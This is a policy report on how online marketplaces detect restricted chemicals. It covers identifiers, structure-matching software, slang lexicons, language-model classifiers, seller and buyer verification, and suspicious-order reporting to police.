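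Customs codes, by contrast, can be too broad. They classify goods for tariffs and trade statistics and, like CAS numbers, don't depend on what a seller calls the product, but a single code may cover both controlled and uncontrolled chemicals. Officials can use tables to connect the codes to control lists. *Twelfth Meeting of the Chaudfontaine Group* (European Studies Unit, University of Liège, 2023) includes one for EU customs codes in its survey of trade-control tools. A matching code is a good reason to look more closely at a shipment, but it often can't settle whether the goods are controlled. Some Canadian regulatory programmes don't identify goods by customs code at all, according to a notice from the Canada Border Services Agency. Their matching criteria may instead include the intended use or a licence.

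Identifiers are no help if the seller leaves them out. A consumer product may be sold under a brand name, and a small trader may not know the CAS numbers of its ingredients. McAllister and Holt's *Strengthening Global Customs to Prevent Chemical Diversion* reports that even customs officers, who work from formal declarations, often lack standard identifiers. It recommends requiring CAS numbers and systematic chemical names on customs declarations.

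A marketplace could impose a similar requirement in its chemical categories and hold any listing that lacked a number. Amazon already uses identifiers this way for energy labels. When a seller enters the product's number from the EU's energy-label registry, the label appears on the page. For chemicals, the requirement would affect only sellers who had chosen the right category. The marketplace would also need to check the declarations because some sellers will get them wrong, as four EU governments warned in 2018 during the negotiations over the explosives rules.

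### Software that compares structures

Some laws control whole families of chemicals, defining each family by a common core structure and the groups of atoms that may be attached to it. One entry covers a potentially infinite number of substances, including some that nobody has made yet, so no list of names or numbers can be complete. The Stimson Center notes that even a trained chemist needs time to work out whether a substance belongs to a family, and that a customs officer without that training would find it extremely difficult.

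The Stimson Center and a research group at American University built a prototype to automate the task for chemical-weapons controls. The user enters a name, CAS number or structural code. The program converts this into a two-dimensional diagram of the molecule, standardises the diagram and searches for it in a database of the individual chemicals and families on eight control lists. A database from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons lists known members of each family. The prototype's database instead contains the definition of each family, so the program can also recognise members that chemists create later.

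In tests in 2022, the prototype could find matches quickly "under the right circumstances". Its main weakness was in turning names and numbers into structures, and testers had to look up information in outside databases before they could run a successful search. The program also couldn't extract a chemical's name from a declaration form or process many entries at once, both of which a marketplace would need. The project team tested it with details from real, anonymised customs declarations, according to Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024). At workshops in 2024, participants, including officials from 13 countries, told the team that tools should be affordable, work without an internet connection and check documents as soon as shippers submit them. A marketplace could fairly easily check listings on submission, since sellers type them into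 its own forms.

Converting control lists into chemical structures can also expose errors in the lists. While preparing *Lists of chemical warfare agents and precursors from international nonproliferation frameworks*, researchers found a discrepancy in an official entry for a wartime defoliant.

Even a family definition covers only the substances lawmakers thought to include. *ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser method, which flags substances that resemble ones already controlled. For each of 107 past decisions to control a substance, the program was given only the lists that existed before that decision. It flagged 57 of the 58 substances whose core structure was already on the lists, but only 33 of the 49 with a new core. It also flagged about 5% of the reference substances used to measure false alarms.

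That false-alarm rate is ten times the one in the worked example, so a marketplace could hardly use the method on its entire catalogue. It might be useful for listings that other checks had already identified as chemicals, particularly if a chemist reviewed the doubtful ones. Shao and colleagues' own system can hold uncertain cases for review instead of blocking or allowing them. But every program of this kind requires the substance to be identified first, and a marketplace often has only a product name and a photograph to identify it from.

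### Published policies and removal figures

Amazon describes its policy as deciding which products sellers may offer and what requirements they must meet to offer them. eBay also has policies for prohibited and restricted items. The companies publish large numbers to show how they enforce these policies, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

eBay's *2025 Global Transparency Report* (2026) counts 244.5 million potential violations of its prohibited and restricted items policies that algorithms blocked in 2025, on a site with 2.5 billion live listings. For 2021 the company had reported more than 375 million blocked items. Blocks by its product-safety filters fell from 40.8 million in 2024, according to eBay's *2024 Global Transparency Report*, to 21 million in 2025. Sellers may have attempted fewer unsafe listings, or the filters may have missed more of them. The totals fit either explanation.

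eBay also reports that it blocked 98.2% of prohibited listings before they appeared, down slightly from 98.8% the year before. Like Amazon's figure for trademark infringements, this can't include listings that nobody ever detected. Reports from outsiders do show that a good deal gets past eBay's filters. They led to the removal of 4.3 million listings in 2025, including 1.6 million reported by ordinary users, though many of the others concerned trademarks and copyright. Public authorities used a special portal to get another 21,152 listings removed.

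Amazon is more open about its mistakes. In the second half of 2023, it took 280 million actions against content in its EU store on its own initiative. Software alone took 33 million of them, and Amazon judged 93% of its fully automated decisions to be accurate. If that rate applies to all 33 million, about 2.3 million were wrong. The 93% is much closer to precision than to recall, and is far above the 1.8% in the worked example partly because Amazon leaves the less certain cases to investigators.

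None of these figures is specific to restricted chemicals. eBay gives a separate count for wildlife products (1.8 million blocked or removed in 2025) but not for precursors or poisons. Amazon says it assesses both over- and under-enforcement. An estimate of under-enforcement for chemicals would be especially useful, but producing one by random sampling would take a lot of checking. In the worked example, the filter misses 100 prohibited listings among more than 9.9 million that it doesn't flag, so checkers would have to examine about 100,000 unflagged listings, on average, to find one. They would do better to sample only the chemical categories, or to test the filter with prohibited listings of their own.

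### Where a simple filter is enough

Amazon and Mercari both describe sellers who break the rules without realising it. Such a seller will probably use a product's ordinary name and list it in the obvious category, so even exact matching is likely to catch the listing. A message about the policy may then be enough to fix the problem. A filter also works well for known products with no lawful buyers, such as designer precursors already on its list.

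Keyword lists may find only a small share of other violations. Ueta and colleagues report that Mercari's machine-learning models found about 555 additional violations for every 100 that rules alone found. The result covers all kinds of banned goods, so the gap for chemicals could be larger or smaller.

Even a filter with very low precision can be useful for choosing which listings to examine more closely. The filter in the worked example narrows 10 million listings to about 51,000 while keeping nine-tenths of the prohibited ones, which makes a slower, more careful check practical. If the marketplace used the same filter to remove listings automatically, it would take down about 56 lawful offers for every prohibited one.

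## Slang lexicons and language-model classifiers

A filter that contains only ordinary product names will miss sellers who use names that some buyers recognise but the marketplace's staff do not. A slang lexicon is a maintained list of these informal or coded names for restricted goods. Software can check listings against it, but the list is slow to compile, and many coded names are everyday words, so matches often flag harmless listings. Language models can use the surrounding text to judge what a word means, which makes them much better than lexicons at finding coded references. However, researchers have tested them mostly on drug talk, wildlife products and advertising claims, and hardly at all on explosives precursors or poisons.

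### Building a lexicon

Police lists are the usual starting point for slang lexicons. The DEA's *2018 Slang Terms and Code Words* (2018) draws on law-enforcement and open sources and serves as a quick reference for officers. In Inverse's *We talked to a DEA agent about where they get their absurd weed slang terms*, a spokesman says the terms come from regional offices, police forces, analysts, informants and other federal agencies. Terms from seized messages presumably reach the list through the investigators who read them. Because the list records what officers have come across, it may include words that only a few people in one place ever used.

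Researchers also collect terms from forums and social media. *Illicit drug marketing on social media in Thailand* started with terms from earlier surveillance and published work, then searched public posts for new ones, adding each only after a review confirmed that it was relevant to drug marketing. Its lexicon also includes words about transactions and delivery, which can help separate an offer to sell from a conversation about drugs.

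A language model can speed up the first draft of a slang lexicon. In *Using GPT-3 to Build a Lexicon of Drugs of Abuse Synonyms*, Carpenter and Altman (2023) showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could generate slang terms for drugs and common misspellings of their names. Somebody still has to check the results, because a model can produce plausible names that nobody uses.

Lexicons go out of date quickly. The DEA warned in an earlier edition, *Drug Slang Code Words*, that "additions, deletions, and corrections are inevitable". According to *Detecting Novel and Emerging Drug Terms Using Natural Language Processing*, drug vocabulary may change faster than other vocabulary because people are especially inventive about taboo subjects, and official lists rarely contain the newest terms. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for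 Content Moderation* that enforcement also leads to new terms, because people notice when a platform bans a word they use and invent another.

### Words with innocent meanings

Suppose some traders started calling a banned product an "umbrella". A marketplace would have to choose between adding the word to its lexicon, which would flag every umbrella on the site, and missing the coded offers.

Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, measured how often this kind of match is wrong. They searched a sample of Twitter posts from September 2022 for three opioid slang terms that also have common innocent meanings. For one term, 33 of 492 posts (6.7%) were about opioids. For another, 28 of 5,895 were, so a moderator searching for that word would have to read about 210 posts to find a relevant one. For the third, 6.6% of the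 posts the researchers labelled were relevant.

The researchers also tried six published lexicons on 4,062 posts by users in New York and California, of which 114 were about opioids. The lexicons found between 5% and 39% of the relevant posts. For four of them, at least 84% of the flags were correct, but for the DEA's list only about 5% were. The DEA's list also missed a post containing the words "fentanyl" and "opioid" because it included neither word. Leaving out ambiguous words can make a lexicon's flags more accurate, but people often choose those words when they want to avoid notice.

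### How software infers a coded meaning

If a buyer asks how pure an umbrella is, a reader can tell that "umbrella" is a code word without knowing what it stands for. Zhu and colleagues tried to automate both finding code words and working out their meanings. They used BERT, a language model that Google had trained to predict words hidden from a sentence.

Their program took forum sentences that contained a known drug name, hid the name, and discarded the sentences that gave few clues to it. A sentence about a series of overdoses leaves few possibilities for the missing word, but a sentence asking why something is hard to find could be about almost anything. BERT then predicted which words would fit the gaps in the remaining sentences, and those that fitted well became candidates for coded names. A second program used the sentences in which people had written each candidate to estimate which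 drug it meant.

Earlier methods had mostly given each word a single numerical representation, so the innocent uses of a common word obscured the coded ones. Zhu and colleagues did considerably better, but even in their best results only 40–45% of the top 20 candidates were correct. Their method also still produced a list of words. A moderator could use it to update a lexicon, but the lexicon would still flag innocent uses of those words, such as "umbrella" meaning an actual umbrella.

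*Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the South Korean university KAIST, presents JEDIS, a system that classifies each use of a word separately. JEDIS hides the word and estimates from the rest of the sentence whether a drug name belongs there. Some sentences fit almost any word, since people can say they love a drug or love Fridays in the same way, so a second component examines the word itself. The context still counts for at least 90% of the final score. To train the system without human labelling, the researchers used 46 unambiguous drug names from the DEA's list as positive examples and a selection of other nouns as negative ones. If the names weren't hidden during training, the system might simply memorise them.

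They tested it on 1,000 sentences from drug-related Reddit forums and 1,000 from the forum of Silk Road, a dark-web market that the FBI closed in 2013. None of the sentences contained any of the 46 names.

| Method | Recall, Reddit | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Silk Road | Precision, Silk Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' word list | 26% | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| JEDIS | 62% | 67% | 69% | 58% |
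| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 43% | 79% | 39% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, received detailed instructions but no special training. Of the three methods, it caught the most drug terms and raised the most false alarms. All the text dates from between 2008 and 2017, so the test doesn't measure how well any of these methods would handle current slang. The text also came from places where people mostly discuss drugs, and about one noun in eleven was a drug term. Coded offers are far rarer on a general marketplace, so a much larger share of flags there would be wrong.

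### General-purpose models as detectors

Large language models have largely replaced these purpose-built systems in recent research, because a moderator can describe the task in ordinary language instead of assembling training data. Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to decode 69 coded terms that social media users had adopted to avoid moderation. GPT-4 got 79.4% right from the term alone. When the researchers added an example sentence for each term it had missed, the total rose to 98.5%. The test was fairly easy, because they told the model what kind of alteration to expect, refined their instructions on the same terms they used to report results, and chose many terms that news outlets had already explained.

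Carpenter and colleagues ran a harder test with GPT-4, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. One term meant an opioid in only 28 of the 5,895 posts that contained it. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged five others, all of which the person labelling the posts had been unsure about. Gemini found 27 but wrongly flagged 45. Even so, 38% of Gemini's flags were correct, compared with 0.5% if every post containing the term had been flagged.

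The models found 69–97% of the relevant posts in the New York and California data, where they had no particular word to look for, while the best lexicon found 39%. The four precise lexicons still produced fewer false alarms than any model. The recall figures are probably too high, at least for GPT-4, because the researchers labelled every post it had flagged or marked as uncertain but only 1,500 of the far larger number it had rejected. Most of the relevant posts it missed would therefore have gone unlabelled.

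The team also simulated new slang by replacing the ambiguous word in each of 80 posts about opioids and 80 unrelated posts with the name of a Pokémon character. The models' average recall was 59%, while the DEA lexicon's fell to 10%. On average, 98% of the posts a model flagged were about opioids. This is good evidence that a model can recognise new code words, although it will miss many of them. Real slang might be easier or harder to recognise, since the Pokémon names surely appeared in the models' training data in other contexts.

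GPT-4's content filter blocked 267 of the 5,895 posts, usually because they were violent or sexual. None turned out to be about opioids, and the researchers counted them all as irrelevant. But the filter might also block listings for dangerous goods, so a marketplace would need to send any listing the filter blocked to a person instead of letting it through.

Other messages are hard to interpret even with context. For *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) found groups on the chat service Discord using search terms related to cybercrime and other harmful activity, then picked 100 difficult messages from 1.28 million posted there. In 92 of the 100, at least one term had a meaning missing from WordNet, a standard database of English words, and in 73 the meaning was missing from Wiktionary as well.

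Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages before and after it, and finally with the full channel history, web searches and help from a language model. They then agreed on a reference interpretation, which a security expert reviewed. Other students judged whether each earlier interpretation matched it. The researchers gave the same messages to two of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's supervision.

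| Reader | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | not tested |

With only 40 surrounding messages, the larger model scored close to students who had every resource. But the students were working in Japanese on slang that was mostly English, and an experienced moderator would surely have scored higher than 5.3. The scores in the last column also have a built-in advantage, because the same students wrote the reference interpretations.

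The models' mistakes are probably more informative than their scores. When a coded phrase also made sense literally, a model sometimes gave a fluent literal reading and missed the coded meaning. Fluent wrong answers are hard for reviewers to spot. The models also had trouble with abbreviations specific to one group, but less with altered spellings. Human confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy either, as the students' confidence averaged 79% when they were right and 76% when they were wrong.

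A marketplace listing has no conversation around it, so classifying listings one at a time is closer to the message-alone test. The marketplace could make up for some of the missing context by giving the model the seller's other listings and customer reviews.

Language models are not always worth the expense. Tran and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, to classify dark web pages, and compared them with older methods. They used 4,178 pages and kept 418 of them for the final test. A support vector machine, a decades-old technique that here used weighted word counts, classified pages as illicit or not with 90% accuracy, compared with 89% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. The support vector machine classified about four more pages correctly than Llama did.

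Llama did better at sorting pages into 40 categories. Its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74% against 72%, but on a score that weights rare and common categories equally, it reached 0.61 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for Gemma and 0.44 for the older method. These scores are rough because there were only about ten test pages per category on average. The pages also came from sites that sellers run beyond the reach of ordinary moderation, where they have less reason to disguise their offers than on a consumer marketplace.

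### EVADE-Bench

Sellers on consumer marketplaces sometimes produce evasive content, which is text or images altered so that readers understand the offer but filters don't detect it. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from real Chinese e-commerce listings. The listings were for body shaping, women's health, men's health, height growth, weight loss and health supplements. The models had to decide which advertising rules, if any, each text or image broke.

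The researchers, several of whom work for Alibaba, started with 25,380 texts and 48,000 images. They removed duplicates, sampled for variety, and discarded any example on which all their models, large and small, agreed. Experts in advertising law labelled the rest. These examples are harder than ordinary listings, so the scores understate how well the models would do on a whole site.

Partial accuracy counts an answer as correct if it includes at least one of the right labels. Full accuracy requires exactly the right set. On text, different models achieved the best partial score, 54.6%, and the best full score, 31.6%. Human experts scored 69.3% on partial accuracy and 57.0% on full accuracy. In a second version of the task, the researchers merged overlapping rules and gave the models all 26 resulting categories at once.

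| Measure | Best model, separate rules | Best model, merged rules | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, partial | 54.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | 59.6% (GPT-4.1) | 69.3% |
| Text, full | 31.6% (GPT-4.1) | 54.7% (Qwen-max) | 57.0% |
| Images, partial | 58.8% (Claude 3.7) | 70.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 69.2% |
| Images, full | 27.0% (GPT-4o) | 59.6% (GPT-4o) | 51.4% |

Merging the rules made the instructions about six times longer, yet the best full score on text rose by 23 percentage points. The listings were no less evasive than before, so much of the original difficulty must have come from overlapping categories. The experts' scores also suggest this, since they matched the full set of reference labels only a little more than half the time. Xu and colleagues report the human scores alongside the separate rules, so they can only be compared loosely with the merged-rule results.

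The researchers also examined 100 of GPT-4o's errors on images. In 79 of them, the model identified the relevant content but failed to find the right rule or misinterpreted it. Only four came from distorted or partly hidden images. Splitting the work between two models raised full accuracy slightly, from 29.1% for GPT-4o alone to 32.8% when GPT-4o described the image and GPT-4.1 applied the rules to the description.

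EVADE-Bench sometimes tests whether a model can see through a disguise and sometimes whether it can apply advertising law. It doesn't cover restricted materials. The rule for those may be simpler, since a chemical is either on a list or not, but identifying the product may take more specialised knowledge. Newer models have superseded all 26 that it tested, so its scores are a poor guide to what a marketplace could achieve now. The gain from clearer rules is more likely to last, and a marketplace can write them without waiting for a better model.

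### NYU's wildlife monitor

Running a large model on every listing can be expensive. *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running GPT-4 on 700,000 advertisements would cost about $14,000, or two cents each. At that price, a single pass over eBay's 2.5 billion live listings would cost $50 million. Models have become much cheaper since, but sellers keep adding and changing listings.

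The researchers, led from New York University, used GPT-4 to label a small sample and trained a much smaller classifier on those labels. A random sample would have contained few useful examples, because most search results for an animal's name are toys, clothes or ornaments. Their program therefore sorted the advertisements into groups of similar items and sampled from different groups. It gradually drew more from groups that had produced relevant advertisements, while still sampling the others. After each round, it used the new labels to improve the classifier, which then helped choose the next sample.

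They measured the results by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On leather from endangered animals, the small classifier scored 0.855 and GPT-4 scored 0.850. GPT-4 was better on shark products, scoring 0.946 to the classifier's 0.873, and slightly better on animal products in general. Labelling the leather sample cost about $40, while having GPT-4 classify the whole collection would have cost about $3,350. When the researchers used smaller, cheaper models to label the samples, no classifier scored above 0.7.

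They also trained classifiers on examples chosen with experts' keyword lists. The classifier for sharks had 94% precision but only 67% recall, because the keywords favoured some kinds of product over others. So a lexicon can introduce gaps even when it only selects the training data. Pictures improved the results for leather but not for animal products in general, and the researchers note that a seller's picture may not show the item for sale.

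The monitor operates from outside the marketplaces. Barbosa, Chakraborty and Freire's *A Flexible and Scalable Approach for Collecting Wildlife Advertisements on the Web* (2024) describes an earlier collection of almost a million advertisements from 41 marketplaces in 20 languages. According to NYU's *Tracking Wildlife Trafficking in the Age of Online Marketplaces*, the system later gathered more than 11 million in 34 days. NYU also reports that products from threatened sharks and rays still circulate widely on eBay despite its restrictions. Such findings go out of date quickly. In a study covered by Mongabay's *Endangered shark trophies dominate the online wildlife trade study finds* (2025), eBay had 81% of the 546 listings, but the data were from 2018, and eBay has since banned products from many endangered species.

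A similar monitor for chemicals could give regulators an independent estimate of what marketplace filters miss, which the companies' own figures don't provide. It would probably be less accurate than the wildlife version, since an expert can often recognise a shark's jaw in a photograph but not a chemical in a bottle.

### The cost to lawful speech

Harm reduction means giving people who use drugs information that makes their use less dangerous, such as a warning about a contaminated supply. People who write these warnings use many of the same words as sellers. TalkingDrugs' *Algospeak and the Harm Reduction Consequences of Content Moderation* reports that drug-education channels on YouTube lost advertising income and viewers after the company changed its algorithms, and that YouTube deleted some harm-reduction channels. It also describes moderators removing posts about drugs that are legal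 where the poster lives. These cases show that the harm is real, but TalkingDrugs is an advocacy outlet and gives no figures for how often it happens.

Lexicons may make the problem worse over time. Lawful speakers also turn to coded words when they expect a filter to block them. Fillies and Paschke give online sex education as an example. If a compiler then collects those words from public posts, the lexicon will flag the educators again.

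A model that understands context can avoid flagging the umbrella seller, but it may still flag the educator, whose posts are about drugs. One post in Carpenter and colleagues' data discussed the danger of illicit fentanyl and the need for enforcement and funding, and all four models correctly labelled it as opioid-related. A platform that removed everything with that label would remove this warning too. Moderators need to ask the model whether somebody is offering to sell something, rather than whether the text mentions a drug.

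Sometimes a post's text doesn't contain the information a classifier needs. Song and colleagues note that people discuss prescription medicines similarly whether or not they have a prescription, and that how to handle such posts could be a matter of policy. Carpenter and colleagues support tracking opioid trends across whole populations but strongly oppose using their method for automated censorship or for profiling individuals. They argue that no analysis of someone's posts can reliably establish whether they use opioids.

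Slang lexicons probably produce fewer false positives on a marketplace than on social media, because a listing is already an offer to sell. But marketplaces also carry books about drugs and kits for testing them, and their lexicons could flag both.

### Do models favour defenders or sellers?

One argument that AI favours defenders is that models can interpret context and many languages, which lexicons and most human moderators can't. Carpenter and colleagues' tests provide strong evidence on context. Every model found far more opioid posts than any lexicon, and the models recognised more than half of the posts with invented slang.

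The evidence on how detectors perform across languages is weaker. Tran and colleagues' data covered more than 20 languages, but about 85% of it was English, and they did not report scores for each language. In EVADE-Bench, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored about the same on Chinese text as a Chinese model a tenth of its size. A marketplace that chose a detector for its performance in English could therefore have much poorer protection in other languages without realising it.

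The opposing argument is that sellers can use the same knowledge. Carpenter and Altman had GPT-3 generate drug slang to help health researchers, but others could use the output for different purposes. A would-be buyer might also ask a chatbot what a term means. Sellers also have an advantage because they can reword an offer after a platform rejects it. None of these studies tested a detector against people who were adapting to it, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on fixed data will probably get worse as sellers change their language. It is unclear how many sellers use AI to write coded listings. Many may not need to, since people were inventing slang long before language models existed.

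On an open marketplace, defenders probably gain more from language models than evaders do. A seller who wants to reach strangers has to leave enough clues for them to understand the offer, and a model can use the same clues. The platform also has the seller's other listings and past violations, which an outsider with the same model doesn't have. This advantage depends on the platform running a capable model and updating it. A small classifieds site that still relies on an old lexicon doesn't benefit, but its sellers can use the same chatbots as everyone else.

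The advantage is much smaller when buyer and seller have agreed on a term privately. The listing may then contain no clue, and will most naturally read as innocent. Better language models can't recover information that isn't in the text, so any chance of detecting such a sale depends on what the marketplace can learn about the buyer and seller.

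## Checking sellers and buyers and reporting suspicious orders

A listing with nothing suspicious in its wording may still come from a seller the marketplace has already banned, or attract a buyer who can't explain what the chemical is for. Checks on sellers, buyers and orders can catch some of these sales, but the few official tests suggest that sellers often don't carry them out. Dutch police staff made 82 suspicious test purchases of explosives precursors, and no seller reported any of them.

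### What a seller submits

The small supplier from the earlier example applies for a seller account with an identity document, a company number and bank details. The marketplace checks that the person, the company and the bank account belong together, then looks the company up in an official register to confirm that it exists and is still trading. The register can't confirm that the applicant represents the company, so a careful marketplace contacts the company using the details in the register instead of those on the application.

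The marketplace can also compare the names with sanctions lists and its own record of removed sellers. A Chinese or Arabic name can be spelled several ways in Latin letters, so screening software looks for close matches. A match is rarely conclusive because many people share names, so a reviewer compares addresses, dates of birth or registration numbers before deciding.

To confirm that a supplier may sell a particular chemical, a marketplace needs a licence or registration number and an official list to check it against. TRACIT (2024), an industry coalition against illicit trade, attributes online pesticide sales by unlicensed sellers partly to weak checks at sign-up, and notes that trade-licence rules for physical shops have not always applied uniformly online. TRACIT has an interest in blaming platforms, but German officials monitoring online sales have met similar difficulties. BVL's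 *Pflanzenschutzmittel im Internet* (2026), an announcement from the federal consumer protection office, reports that 45% of the pesticide sellers checked in 2025 were based outside Germany. Officials often couldn't tell from an offer whether the product had German authorisation.

Documents about the goods may matter as much as documents about the seller. The Swedish Chemicals Agency analysed 139 toys, electronic goods and other articles bought online. It found unlawful levels of chemicals in 26% of those from conventional web shops, 64% from marketplaces and 72% from drop-shipping stores, which pass orders to a supplier and never handle the goods. The study concerned contamination, so its findings don't apply directly to precursors, but a seller who never sees a product is less able to answer questions about what is in it.

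### Finding a removed seller's other accounts

A marketplace that removes a seller has to recognise the same seller under a new name. Software can check each new account for details it shares with closed ones, such as a bank account, a contact address or a set of product photographs. Engineers often represent the results as a network, in which each account is a point and each shared detail is a line between two points. An investigator can start from a closed account and follow the lines to linked accounts.

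A single shared detail may be weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same seller. Suppose a marketplace receives a million new accounts, of which 100 belong to sellers it has removed. Half of these returning sellers share a detail with their old account, and one in 1,000 unrelated accounts also matches a removed account on that detail. The software would flag 50 returning sellers and about 1,000 unrelated accounts, for a precision of about 5%. If the marketplace also required a match on a second, equally informative detail, the software would flag 25 returning sellers and only one unrelated account. Precision would rise to 96%, but recall would fall from 50% to 25%.

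This calculation assumes that the two coincidences are independent, but often they aren't. Unrelated firms in a shared office may have the same address and internet connection. Relatives, former employees and clients of the same accountant can also look like a single seller. Closing accounts automatically on this evidence would sometimes ruin a lawful business, so a marketplace should normally respond to a link by asking for more documents.

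### Sanctioned and indicted sellers on wholesale sites

Latham's study for C4ADS shows that some marketplaces miss even sellers whose names the US government has published. In October 2026, the US Treasury's sanctions list included 54 Chinese companies and individuals designated under an executive order on the illicit drug trade. C4ADS mapped the connections of these entities and of companies in related criminal cases, and investigated what they were still doing. Nine entities had advertisements on three US-registered wholesale marketplaces. Five were under sanctions, two were under indictment, and the DEA had seized the web domains of the other two.

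For the five sanctioned companies, the problem is enforcement, because the executive order already prohibits US-registered companies from dealing with them. The Treasury designated all five in 2023, and their advertisements were still online about three years later. Latham says only that hosting the advertisements "may violate" sanctions law, since a marketplace could argue that displaying a page is not the kind of dealing the order prohibits. A marketplace would have a weaker defence if it claimed not to have known who the advertiser was, because the Treasury can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge. Screening advertisers against such a short list is also cheap, even for a small site.

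No comparable prohibition covers the other four entities, so Latham describes their advertisements as a gap in policy. A marketplace may remove the advertisements but has no clear legal duty to do so. One reasonable argument against an automatic duty is that an indicted company may be acquitted. A marketplace could instead hold the account until the company answers questions about its products and customers. The Treasury could also sanction the four entities, which would bring them under the existing prohibition without a new law.

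Latham's advice to screen customers against sanctions lists and indictment records applies to marketplaces too, and Latham also recommends flagging accounts tied to known restricted sellers. The study started with names the authorities had already published, so it can't show how many other sellers are in the same trade. It also doesn't establish what share of restricted companies the marketplaces kept out. It is good evidence of a basic failure on three sites but much weaker evidence about wholesale marketplaces in general.

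### How a seller checks a buyer

When an order arrives, the supplier must establish whether the buyer is a private person or a business. Private buyers can't lawfully obtain restricted explosives precursors in most of the EU. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists prohibitions in 16 member states and licensing schemes in eight, some of which cover only a few substances. For the other three, it cites only the national law.

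The European Commission's guidelines recommend that an online seller ask a buyer who has a licence for scans of the licence and identity document before completing the sale. The seller checks that both documents name the same person and appear authentic, and that the licence covers the product and the amount. If anything is unclear, the seller can contact the authority that issued the licence. An online seller can also instruct the courier to record the sale on the licence at the door, so that the next seller can see what the buyer has already obtained.

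A business buyer gives its trade and intended use in a standard statement, which the supplier checks for consistency. A farm would have an obvious reason to order an agricultural chemical, but a graphic design studio would have to explain why it needed one. The supplier also checks that the person placing the order is authorized to buy for the company. The European Commission gives the example of a student who has all of a university's details and understands the product well, but probably has no authority to buy for it.

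The European Commission found that the buyer checks under the earlier law let companies acquire precursors for which they had no professional need, and that recording transactions had not deterred criminals. A seller who only files the customer's statement would again be relying on records as a deterrent. A specialist wholesaler may recognise an implausible answer at once, but a general web shop with an automated checkout may have nobody who reads it. AI shopping agents further complicate these checks because the answers may not come from a person.

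A seller need not repeat the full check for every business order, because a verification remains valid for a year if later orders do not differ significantly from earlier ones. This rule does not apply to licensed private buyers. If a supplier has 40 business customers who each order once a month, and each verification takes ten minutes, checking every order would take 80 hours a year. Checking each customer once would take less than seven hours, plus whatever time the unusual orders need.

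### From a doubtful order to a police report

A buyer can pass an identity check and still place a suspicious order. The European Commission's guidelines add a few warning signs, such as unusual delivery arrangements, to the five in the EU Regulation. Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so the Commission advises sellers and marketplaces to judge each case on its circumstances. A warning sign should make them look more closely, and sometimes one sign is enough to oblige them to report.

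A fuller list of signs is available only to a committee of national officials and industry associations. Keeping it confidential makes it harder for criminals to study, but a small seller who belongs to no association may never learn what is on it.

The European Commission suggests that companies that rely mainly on their records, as marketplaces do, use software that searches orders for regulated products and considers a customer's purchases together. It also recommends that they review past sales every week or month for unusual amounts and locations. Companies can ask their national contact point to help choose search terms, then refine those terms using what the authorities learn from earlier reports. A marketplace can also give sellers a button to alert it to a suspicious order.

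*Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven* (Kruize and Gruter, 2021), an evaluation for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, describes how one home-improvement chain handles suspicious purchases. A cashier who has doubts tells the store's managers, who usually call head office on its 24-hour line. If head office considers the case relevant, the store sends head office the reporting form. The police or the tax authority often call afterwards to ask about camera footage, which head office sends if there is any. Every Monday, head office also reviews unusual sales from all the stores and the website in a single system, but it seldom finds a case that a store has missed.

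In the Netherlands, written reports go to a reporting point at the tax authority's investigation service, which forwards those about explosives to a specialist police team. The team checks what it already knows about the buyer and may ask for more information. If it believes the purchase was lawful, it takes no further action. Otherwise it writes a report for the regional police, who decide whether to investigate.

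The police team registered 413 reports from 2017 to 2020, including six of thefts or losses. Online platforms made 175 of the reports (42%), and their share rose to 51% in 2020. This is encouraging evidence that platforms can detect suspicious orders, although Kruize and Gruter don't separate the platforms' reports by quality. Some companies told the evaluators that they each made dozens or hundreds of reports a year, but the team registered only about 100 a year in total. Many of the other reports may have concerned drug precursors, which the tax investigators handle themselves. Still, Kruize and Gruter doubted that every relevant report reached the police.

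According to the evaluation's English summary, the police team forwarded 90 of the 413 reports (about 22%) for further investigation. The Dutch text gives the number forwarded as 323, but this is probably the number the team did not forward, since 413 minus 90 is 323.

Nobody knows how many of the 90 reports led to an arrest or prevented a crime. Under a 2015 agreement, the regional police were supposed to tell the specialist team what they found, and the team was supposed to inform the company that had made the report, but the team said the regional police did not do this. Companies rarely received more than a formal acknowledgement, which several found discouraging. In June 2020, representatives of drugstore companies visited the team and heard how it had used reports, and they valued the visit highly. Regular feedback would also help a marketplace improve its software, because otherwise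 it can't tell which alerts were useful.

### Test purchases and inspections

The 82 Dutch test purchases are the most direct evidence on whether sellers notice suspicious orders. Between 2016 and 2018, staff from the specialist police team tried to buy precursors in hobby shops, home-improvement stores, drugstores and web shops, using scenarios designed to look suspicious. Shop staff occasionally questioned the buyers, and a few sales were not completed, although all 35 test purchases in 2018 succeeded. Kruize and Gruter found that none of the visits led to a report.

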